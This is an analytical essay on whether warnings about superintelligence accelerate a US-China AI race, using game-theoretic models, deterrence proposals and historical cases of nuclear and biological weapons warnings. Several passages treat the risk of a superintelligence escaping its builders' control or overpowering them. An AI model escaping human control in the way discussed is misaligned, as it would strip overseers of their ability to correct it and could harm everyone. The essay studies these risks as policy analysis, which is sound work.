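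ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, written in late 2026, puts China six to seven months behind the US. Amodei would like a lead of a year or two, roughly two to four times as long. Anthropic argued in a 2026 policy paper that democracies "must lead". The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* describes the paper's hopeful scenario for 2028, in which Washington closes the loopholes in its chip controls and the US lead grows to between 12 and 24 months. That would be as long as Amodei wants.

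If the lead is too small, one response is to enlarge it first by going faster, which turns the argument for caution into an argument for speed. However, going faster does not create extra time. Suppose American laboratories are 24 months from a dangerous system and Chinese ones are 31 months from it. If the United States insists on getting there first, it has at most 31 months to prepare, whatever it does. A year of work at one and a half times the normal speed would leave it six months from the dangerous system, with China 19 months away. The United States would then have a 13-month lead to use for preparation, but the deadline would still be 31 months from the start.

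The sprint only moves time from the early stages to the late ones, when there are more capable systems to study. That could be a good trade if Amodei is right about the bacteria, but not if the hurry causes accidents or China speeds up in response. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei concedes, about companies, that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Slowing China down, on the other hand, postpones the deadline. People who want a lead for the sake of caution therefore have a much better reason to support containment than acceleration, and Anthropic has lobbied hard for containment. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

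Better security could do as much as chip controls to preserve the American lead. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it were less able to train on the outputs of American models, reuse methods that American laboratories have proved, or steal secrets. The arithmetic above is probably too pessimistic, because when American companies slow down, Chinese ones have less to learn from and slow down somewhat too. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing American research by limiting its inputs would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

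Parrack (2026) thinks America's main advantage is computing power, which people overlook when they measure its lead in months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, he estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. It could then give up some of its lead and win it back later. These are rough estimates, and Parrack warns that the lead in research is "functionally illusory" as long as China can steal American models.

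Many safety measures would barely reduce the US lead, so the country doesn't need to be two years ahead before agreeing to them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete demands of safety campaigners would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent.

#### Who decides to spend it?

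A lead allows a slowdown but doesn't require one. The American lead is also spread across several competing companies. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its American competitors first, and the country as a whole may not slow down at all. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and says they would need the government's help because some agreements are legally difficult. By November he was also proposing legislation that would include speed limits.

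Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei replies in his November essay that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. This counts in his favour, though it is his own account, and Anthropic can give up part of its lead over OpenAI without giving up America's lead over China.

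Other executives don't think the US can give up any of its lead. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in August 2026 that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership, according to The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026). If a month's delay is too much when the lead is six or seven months, it is hard to imagine a lead he would consider large enough. Amodei's wish for a lead "as large as possible" has a milder version of the same problem, because a government that follows this advice can always find a reason to extend the lead for another year before slowing down. Advocates of the argument could fix this by saying in advance what size of lead, or what warning sign in AI systems, should trigger a slowdown.

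#### Will a rival let it stand?

The argument also assumes that China will accept being behind while the United States takes its time, which Aschenbrenner himself doubts. He expects countries falling behind to have a strong incentive to disable the leader's computing centres before its advantage becomes permanent. Bauschard warns that a large American lead could look to China like a "closing window". He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics in which Chinese leaders who fear that American companies are close to AGI might move against Taiwan.

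Aschenbrenner's solution is for the United States to offer its rivals a deal once it is clear that it will win. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept limits on who may build dangerous technology. He wants to make this offer early enough to prevent a desperate attack. But the United States would soon be strong enough to break its promise, and China would have little besides American goodwill to rely on.

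Beijing would find Amodei's 2024 entente even harder to accept than Aschenbrenner's plan, which would leave the Chinese government in power. As Transformer describes it, the entente would reward authoritarian countries for giving up authoritarianism and confront the rest with a superior army. By 2026 Amodei was also calling for cooperation with authoritarian governments on safety, where they could verify each other's compliance. But the 2024 essay is public, and the Chinese Communist Party has every reason to resist an American lead that might end its rule. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told CBS News that China's government sees calls to slow AI down as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". That suspicion is not unreasonable when the call to slow down comes with a plan to keep China as far behind as possible.

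## Whether the case for racing survives its own assumptions

An official persuaded by warnings about superintelligence may believe both that it could give one country a decisive strategic advantage and that it could escape its builders' control. Amodei and Aschenbrenner think a democracy facing both possibilities should at least stay ahead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that it should not want a race at all, because the beliefs that motivate racing also imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

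They grant advocates of racing two assumptions without defending either. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments are fairly rational, care most about their own survival, and understand what superintelligence would mean. Advocates of racing need the second assumption as much as the first, because if China did not understand the importance of superintelligence, it would not be racing and the United States would have no competitor.

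### What the winner risks

Aschenbrenner himself expects a country that is falling behind to be tempted to disable the leader's data centres. Katzke and Futerman argue that China might take that risk if an American project were about to disarm China's nuclear forces. A limited attack on data centres and chip factories, by hacking or with conventional missiles, could then look less dangerous than waiting.

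They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. China might fail to grasp what superintelligence means, but this contradicts the assumption that governments understand it. The United States might keep its progress secret, but enormous data centres are hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might hold off attacking because it expects to win, but then it must be so close behind that the United States has no time to spare for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem either, because stopping China from keeping up by stealing American research would give it more reason to attack.

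Rendall and colleagues are less sure that China would attack. Policymakers who have never seen a superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over a rival's apparently harmless computers. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. If disbelief helps keep the peace, a warning that convinces Beijing of AI's power makes a preventive war more likely.

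Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that it is both worse and more likely if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage. It is worse because a system that can defeat every army can also defeat the army of the country that built it. It is more likely because a lead becomes decisive only if AI improves too quickly for rivals to catch up or interfere, which leaves little time to find out whether the old methods of control still work. This is the best part of their case, since an advocate of racing can't claim that the advantage would be decisive and then assume that the danger is small.

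Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Many of their methods also test whether a system is dangerous, which does little good if competition keeps the company or government running the test from stopping.

Even a system that does what its owner wants could end American democracy. Anyone whose system gives them a decisive advantage over the Chinese army also has a decisive advantage over Congress and the courts, and Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely. The obedient robotic army that Aschenbrenner fears could serve a dictator in Washington as well as in Beijing. A race also pushes the government to build the system quickly and in secret, which gives the public the least chance to decide who should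 control it.

### When the AI wins

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, argued in Time in 2023 that someone can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, which can make rushing the losing move. She compared AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks his neighbor might sprint and trusts himself to do it more carefully.

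People often reply that companies and countries are already racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, answers that this doesn't show racing is good for them. She imagines several cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies get one. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and the other cities' hurry is no evidence of which.

However, the comparison doesn't settle what a city should do if it thinks the horse probably contains treasure. That depends on the odds, how much the treasure is worth, and what a rival would do with it.

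### Trust dilemmas and prisoner's dilemmas

Advocates of racing often treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race, even though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, a country prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone, and it races only if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone, so the outcome depends largely on what each expects of the other.

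In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace uses three games to show how a weapon's danger changes the incentive to build it. In each, two players own goods worth 10 units apiece, and building a weapon costs 1. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, so both build. In what she calls a suicide race, any building destroys everything, so neither player has a reason to build just because the other might. In the third game, building has a 50 per cent chance of destroying everything. A player who builds alone expects to lose 1 unit. If both build, each expects to lose 6, while a player who holds back as the other builds expects to lose 10. Each player's best choice is to do whatever the other does, which makes this a trust dilemma.

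In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 to a country, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower racing alone to 3, because even the winner may not get a decisive advantage, and raise mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation would bring benefits of its own. These two changes turn the game into a trust dilemma.

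*Against racing to AGI* says that only the order of its numbers matters, but an advocate of racing would dispute that order. The paper's case also rests partly on doubting that the first superintelligence is certain to dominate the world. A campaigner who convinces officials that it is certain takes away one of the paper's reasons for restraint.

Katzke and Futerman accept the power claim in full but conclude too quickly that the race is still a trust dilemma. They say that if racing has a "non-negligible" chance of ending in war, loss of control or the collapse of a country's political system, both countries would prefer that neither built superintelligence, and so neither would build it if it trusted the other. Both countries may well have that preference, but in a prisoner's dilemma, too, both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. In a trust dilemma, each side must also prefer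 mutual restraint to winning alone, and a small danger may not be enough to create that preference.

Katzke and Futerman's own example shows how a government could conclude that it should build superintelligence. Suppose the United States thinks its superintelligence would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese domination. A government that considers these two outcomes equally bad will build, because 10 per cent is less than 20. They answer that an agreement could lower the 20 per cent.

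### A worked example

The following example is invented for illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Two countries each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. If neither races, both get 0. A country that reaches superintelligence first and keeps control of it gains V, and the other loses V. If the AI escapes control, each country loses L, which is 100 throughout. The chance of losing control is q if only one country races and p if both do. If both race, each is equally likely to come first.

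A country that races alone can expect (1 − q)V − qL, which is better than mutual restraint when q is below V/(V + L). If V is 10 and L is 100, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9 per cent. If a warning about AI's power raises V to 50, the threshold rises to 50/150, or about 33 per cent, so q must be nearly four times as high to deter a country from racing alone.

A country that holds back while the other races has an expected payoff of −(1 − q)V − qL. If both race, each country's chances of winning and losing cancel out, leaving it an expected payoff of −pL.

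| V | q | p | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 2% | 48.5 | −50.5 | −2 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 50 | 15% | 30% | 27.5 | −57.5 | −30 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 50 | 40% | 50% | −10 | −70 | −50 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 15% | 30% | −6.5 | −23.5 | −30 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

With a 1 or 2 per cent danger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, but they lose fairly little by racing. At 15 and 30 per cent they are still in a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up at −30 when they could have had 0. Each government understands that a race has a 30 per cent chance of ending in disaster, but races because holding back alone looks worse. They reach a trust dilemma only at 40 and 50 per cent.

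The bottom row has the same 15 and 30 per cent dangers, but the prize is worth only 10, and both countries hold back whatever the other does. In this example, convincing two governments of AI's power is enough to start a race between them, even though both believe in the danger throughout. A warning can therefore backfire even when officials accept all of it, if the danger they accept is too small to outweigh the prize.

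The danger may well be too small to reach the threshold. According to AI Impacts, the median AI researcher in 2022 put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent. That is close to the threshold when V is 10 and far below it when V is 50. The estimate was for AI in general, and the danger from a race could be higher.

A trust dilemma doesn't guarantee restraint either. With dangers of 40 and 50 per cent, a country should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. With dangers of 60 and 70 per cent, it needs to be only 20 per cent sure. Katzke and Futerman are therefore right that an agreement can survive imperfect checks when racing is dangerous enough, but with the lower dangers the checks would still have to be good.

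The case for racing depends largely on how bad losing the race is compared with extinction. In the example, L is twice as large as the larger V. If a government thinks losing control would be a hundred times as bad as losing the race, a danger of 1 per cent is enough to stop it from racing alone. If it thinks the two are equally bad, the danger must reach 50 per cent. Governments have sometimes leaned towards the second view. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when scientists wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, saying it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

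The example leaves out war, which would make racing less attractive. If racing alone also had a 22 per cent chance of starting a war that stopped the project and left each country with a loss of 100, the second row would become a trust dilemma. V also rises in the example while q stays the same, which Katzke and Futerman would reject because they think a more decisive AI is harder to control. There are no companies or third countries, and neither country can watch its rival and change course. The example also omits the benefits that both countries might get from safe AI. The danger is fixed, although a country that races can still choose how careful to be.

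### Models in which racers choose how careful to be

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is the best-known model of that choice. In the model, several teams are building AI, and none can opt out. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance that the world avoids a disaster.

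The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds somebody else winning. Enmity ranges from none, where a team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, to full, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. More teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, especially when cutting corners on safety helps a team win more than skill does. In the model's terms, warning that a Chinese victory would mean permanent tyranny is a way of raising enmity.

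More surprisingly, the danger grows as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams have full enmity and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead, because otherwise the other team could overtake it by taking no care at all. The lead is one-third on average, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent.

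*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, assumes instead that a lead only makes victory more likely. Information can then help or harm, because teams that discover they are closely matched compete harder and take more risks, while teams that discover a wide gap can relax. If so, news that China is only a few months behind the US is the kind most likely to make both countries careless. However, both models are about learning who is ahead, and learning how dangerous AI is could have a very different effect.

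In Grace's own models in AI Impacts, one side's safety work can protect everybody. In one case she describes, an AI whose makers took no care has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into speed, so a player who puts everything into safety has no chance of winning. Safety is still the better choice in her model, because half of the player's safety work also makes the rival's AI safer, and this is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe system. Grace says the models probably aren't very good and that the answer changes with the numbers, but they illustrate how a country may have reason to slow down even if its rival is certain to race.

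### What advocates of racing reply

Some advocates don't accept the danger. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025) describes the Trump administration as sceptical that AI could escape control, and current and former White House insiders as more worried about the United States losing. For them the top row of the table is about right. *The Manhattan Trap* won't persuade them, because they would race even if they agreed that its assumptions lead to a trust dilemma at higher levels of danger.

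Others accept the danger but think the rival will build superintelligence anyway. Grace reports that friends have told her a version of this: even if a race will very likely kill everyone, there is some chance of surviving it, and then the whole future depends on whose values the AI serves. She replies that any humans with such an AI at their disposal might do about equally well. Her friends answer that the other side may be more foolish, or less willing to use safety research. Their argument is hard to dismiss, because a small chance of survival can matter a lot if the future is valuable enough. But it works only if racing doesn't itself reduce that chance by much.

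Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races gives its rival a reason to do the same. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, found that China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. An advocate of racing can answer that a secret project would look the same from outside, though its data centres would be hard to hide.

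Advocates also share Amodei's view that safety researchers learn most from studying advanced AI, and they add that AI itself could do much of the research. OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher for this purpose, but it disbanded the team responsible in 2024, reportedly without giving it the promised share of computing power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that research on advanced systems helps, but point out that it can't solve every problem. Better engineering won't by itself persuade China not to start a preventive war, or stop an American faction from misusing an AI that obeys it.

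Aschenbrenner proposes using part of a lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the government will want to, while the Trump administration has pursued dominance and shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

The last common reply is that treaties don't work because countries cheat. In response, Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspectors must see enough to catch cheating without learning secrets that make the other side less safe. That balance looks hopeless for AI in general, since armies and hospitals may use much the same systems. But a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres, and no economy would yet depend on its product, so inspectors could check for one without seeing much else. Katzke and Futerman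 concede that this gets harder if developers learn to use less computing power or to spread the work over many sites.

### Deterrence instead of a race

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a way to prevent a race without relying on trust. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Meta's Alexandr Wang. They call the proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each major power warns the others that it will disable any project that comes close to superintelligence. It would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every power expects this, none has much reason to start racing.

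In the worked example, the threat reduces the value of racing alone, because a lone racer no longer expects to finish. But an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian research institute, argues that deterrence can't stop the race. It describes a "suicide region", like the second row of the table, in which states race despite a high probability of catastrophe because they consider certain defeat worse. This is a strong objection to the hope that fear of a shared disaster will restrain anyone. It is weaker against sabotage, which can stop a project whether or not its builders are afraid.

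Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise more practical problems with deterrence in *Against racing to AGI*. Attacks on data centres wouldn't stop researchers from finding ways to train AI with less computing power, so deterrence would probably delay superintelligence rather than prevent it. Sabotage and hacking may stop working as companies improve their defences, which would leave only missiles. A government could also attack a data centre that it wrongly believed was training a forbidden system. They think deterrence might still be worth trying if a catastrophe looked imminent, but they can't say whether deterrence or a race would be more likely to end in nuclear war.

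Deterrence also requires governments to believe that superintelligence would be either decisive or extremely dangerous, and to know that their rivals believe it too. A government that thinks AI is just another industry won't risk a conflict to stop someone else's project, and it won't expect anyone to attack its own. Warnings could create this belief. A government that accepted the power claim might then threaten its rival's data centres instead of speeding up its own laboratories, which would slow development but make war more likely.

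## Earlier warnings about nuclear and biological weapons

Scientists warned about nuclear and biological weapons long before anyone warned about superintelligence. Some warnings came shortly before a weapons programme and others before a treaty, so these cases offer some evidence about when a warning speeds up a dangerous technology and when it helps limit one.

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, explains how a warning can help an enemy. He defines an attention hazard as the risk created by drawing attention to a particularly potent idea, even if the idea is already "known". People who want to do harm have countless ways to do it and must search for the ones most likely to work. A country that publicly debates its worst vulnerabilities shortens their search. If it talks mostly about defending itself against viruses, for example, its enemies may conclude that viruses are more promising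 than explosives. Hiding an idea is also risky, because an enemy who notices may decide that it must be valuable.

### The letter to Roosevelt

In *Leo Szilard*, Bernstein recounts that the physicist conceived of an explosive nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and at first tried to keep the idea from Hitler's scientists. But chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938, and the next year Szilard helped draft a letter to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign. In the letter, dated 2 August 1939, Einstein wrote that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable. He believed that the German government was supporting the research, and he urged the United States to do the same.

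The government was slow to act. OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a US Energy Department history, says Alexander Sachs, an economist and adviser to Roosevelt, brought him the letter on 11 October. Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about funding, but Sachs won him over at breakfast the next morning. Sachs later recalled Roosevelt agreeing that the aim was "to see that the Nazis don't blow us up". Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, which by November had recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments, according to the Library of Congress (2020).

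Szilard had to press the government for even that money. The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* describes another letter that he drafted for Einstein, warning the White House that without the funds Szilard would publish a paper on how a chain reaction in uranium could work. Szilard had feared for years that the Germans would learn about chain reactions, but he was now threatening to tell them to make his own government hurry. He and his colleague Enrico Fermi soon received the money.

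The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that Einstein's 1939 letter made much difference. In *A bomb without Einstein?* (Wellerstein, 2014), he notes that Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and that by early 1941 the uranium committee thought bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to arrive soon. The push to build a bomb came from Britain, where the MAUD Committee had concluded that this would be much easier than the Americans thought. Its emissary, Mark Oliphant, made sure American science administrators understood this, and they took over the work in late 1941. Roosevelt approved a full production programme only in mid-1942, nearly three years after the letter.

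The Nuclear Museum, however, has "no doubt" that the letter was vital, because it led to the committee. But the committee considered the bomb a distant prospect and did little to hurry the country towards one. Wellerstein has the better argument, although it concerns the effect of one letter, not of all the warnings. The MAUD Committee grew out of a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists who also feared a German bomb. Wellerstein thinks that without the British push, the United States would probably not have had a bomb ready by the summer of 1945.

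The letter is also a poor example of a warning that backfired, because Szilard and Einstein were asking for a nuclear programme. In this they were closer to Aschenbrenner than to anyone who wants to pause AI development. But they were wrong about their rival. The German project had little government support and never came close to producing a bomb. By the time this was clear, the American project had its own momentum, and in 1945 Szilard was drafting a petition because he feared what the US would do with the bomb.

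### The cobalt bomb

In January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. A month later Szilard discussed it on the radio with three other scientists, and the University of Chicago published the conversation as *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950). Szilard said that Truman had not explained what hydrogen bombs meant, and that Americans needed correct information about them. The broadcast became famous for his warning about a huge hydrogen bomb encased in cobalt. According to Smith's *Doomsday Men*, such a bomb would fill the atmosphere with radioactivity and end all life on earth.

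Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported soon afterwards that other scientists worried such talk would spread panic. A physicist named Arnold checked Szilard's claim, and that October The Harvard Crimson's *Science Column* (1950) summarized the result, which was that a bomb could not wipe out the human race, "not right now at least".

According to later accounts, the US Air Force requested and seriously studied "salted" bombs of this kind but never deployed them. The claim often appears without a source. Even if it is true, the Air Force did not need Szilard to suggest the idea. Two weeks before the broadcast, Einstein had publicly warned that the hydrogen bomb could poison the atmosphere and annihilate all life. Weapons designers also knew that a nuclear explosion makes nearby materials radioactive. Somebody would probably have studied the cobalt bomb without the broadcast, but nobody had much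 reason to build one, since it would kill the people who used it.

Hans Bethe, another scientist on the programme, made a remark that is more relevant to AI. He had opposed discussing the hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision because it told the Soviet Union that Americans thought the bomb feasible and were making it, which "more or less, forces them to do the same". Once Truman had announced the decision, Bethe wanted a public debate as soon as possible. Military planners had built their strategy around the atomic bomb and could hardly give it up, and he didn't want the same to happen with the hydrogen bomb.

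Bethe's fear about the Soviet Union was reasonable, but Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since the late 1940s, so American silence would have delayed them little, if at all. In hindsight, his argument for speaking was stronger, because a warning has much less chance of stopping a weapon once the armed forces depend on it.

### Al-Qaeda and anthrax

The most direct evidence of an attention hazard comes from al-Qaeda's correspondence. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to the group's military chief, Muhammad Atef, about biological weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes the message, which a journalist found on a computer he bought in Kabul. Al-Zawahiri wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". His enemies, he explained, had kept worrying aloud that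 such weapons were simple to make from materials anyone could get. He may have had in mind William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington.

Al-Zawahiri and Atef started a programme the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The Pakistani microbiologist they recruited could not obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree in science. Al-Qaeda abandoned its laboratory when the American-led invasion of Afghanistan began in October 2001.

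Milton Leitenberg, a specialist in biological weapons, says in *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism* that the Americans who raised the alarm provoked al-Qaeda's biological weapons effort with their "severely overheated discussion". Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) likewise write in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that American concern prompted the group to begin.

Al-Qaeda also had other reasons for pursuing these weapons. It set up a committee on weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, and Bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring them was a religious duty. Harmouch (2026) attributes the group's work on them to this longstanding ambition. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, traced its interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in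 Afghanistan* suggests that frustration with a stalled nuclear project may have played a part. According to the Long War Journal (2005), one al-Qaeda weapons maker, Abu Khabab, had also been working independently before al-Zawahiri wrote his message.

Sharaf-al-Din (1999) reported in March of that year that defendants in an Egyptian trial had confessed that bin Laden's followers had bought germ weapons by post. Nobody appears to have confirmed this, and it is hard to reconcile with al-Qaeda's later failure to find a usable strain.

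Without the American warnings, then, al-Qaeda would still have wanted a weapon of mass destruction. It might have turned to biological weapons later, or worked on chemical weapons instead. That effect is real, and it is the one Bostrom describes, but it is much smaller than giving al-Qaeda the ambition. The warnings may even have misled al-Zawahiri, because officials had exaggerated how easy these weapons are to make.

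Warnings about bioterrorism preceded a far larger programme in the United States. Leitenberg counts $64 billion in government spending on defence against biological weapons in the years after 2001. *Bioweapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the Senate majority leader, Bill Frist, called for research that "even dwarfs the Manhattan Project". But spending reached that scale only after an attack in which somebody posted anthrax to politicians and journalists and killed five people.

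### Warnings that came before limits

Banning a weapon can also draw attention to it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological weapons in war. Lewis and colleagues write that Japan took this as a sign that Western powers thought the weapons useful, and that the ban inspired Japan's Second World War programme. The protocol did not forbid countries to develop or stockpile the weapons, so it drew attention to them while doing little to stop countries from making them.

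Warnings about fallout had a better result. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The designers expected a yield of six megatons and got 15, according to a caption in the reissue of *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, 1950). Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Later that year, Laurents (1954) warned in *Experiment in Annihilation* that even peacetime tests threatened people's well-being. "Laurents" was a pseudonym that Harold Shapiro used because he feared McCarthyism. Thousands of scientists eventually signed petitions against testing, and researchers found radioactive strontium in children's teeth.

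In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened their leaders the year before, and this contributed to the treaty along with the campaigners' warnings. The warnings helped to reduce fallout but didn't stop the arms race. The treaty still allowed underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than it had before.

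Biological weapons came closer to a complete ban than nuclear weapons did. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop or possess them, took effect in 1975. Scientists had warned that they were dangerous, but Nixon's government also considered them unreliable and largely unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. Making them look worthwhile would have encouraged poorer countries to acquire a cheap means of mass killing. American officials could give up biological weapons partly because nobody had persuaded them that the weapons would decide a war.

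The Biological Weapons Convention had no system of inspection. *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) describes how the Soviet Union broke it from the beginning by building a massive secret programme. The United States did not find out for well over a decade, until the programme came to light between 1989 and 1992. The treaty still had some value, since Leitenberg later estimated that the number of countries with such programmes stayed roughly flat, when American officials had claimed it was rising.

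The effect of warnings about nuclear winter is harder to judge. In 1983 a group of scientists including Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests far from the war, so even a country that struck first and suffered no retaliation might starve. Other scientists soon argued that the cooling would be milder. The superpowers began to cut their arsenals a few years after the 1983 research, and Mikhail Gorbachev later said that it had influenced him. But the Soviet economy was failing, and Gorbachev, the country's new leader, wanted better relations with the West, so the cuts might well have happened without the research.

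### When leaders hear a national threat

The worst failure came in 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr met Roosevelt and Churchill separately and urged them to tell the world about the bomb so that countries could agree on how to control it. They refused, and Roosevelt seems to have come away mainly afraid that Bohr would alert the Soviet Union. This resembles Karnofsky's story of a listener who accepts that a technology is powerful but misses the danger. Manhattan Project scientists kept pressing for international control and inspection in 1945, as CERN Courier describes, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a plan.

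The government's scientific advisers gave officials an even plainer warning in October 1949, when they recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. Two of them, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called its very existence a danger to humanity as a whole. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb two months earlier, and Truman went ahead with developing the hydrogen bomb.

Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, studied why great powers so often respond in this way. Scholars of international relations say that leaders "securitize" an issue when they treat it as a threat that justifies extraordinary measures, and call it "macrosecuritization" when the measures are meant to protect humanity rather than one country. Sears argued that macrosecuritization usually fails because it requires the great powers to agree, and rivalry leads each of them to see the danger as a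 threat to its own nation. For example, a US president who thinks of the hydrogen bomb mainly as a Soviet threat will want to build one, even though the weapon can threaten everybody.

This supports a weaker version of the second premise. Truman's advisers had told him about the danger, and he may have believed them, but he still put the national threat first.

### How AI compares

| Warning | Would the builder suffer? | Was a rival a worry? | Could outsiders check? | What followed |
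|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1939 | Not from its own bomb | Yes, and possibly ahead | No | Slow research, then a bomb |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Only in a war | Yes, close behind | Barely | A bomb |
| Fallout, 1954–63 | Yes, immediately | Yes | Yes, for tests in the air | A partial ban |
| Biological weapons, 1969–75 | Possibly, if disease spread | Less, given nuclear weapons | No | A ban, with massive cheating |
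| Superintelligence, 2026 | Yes, if it escapes control | Yes, close behind | In part | Undecided |

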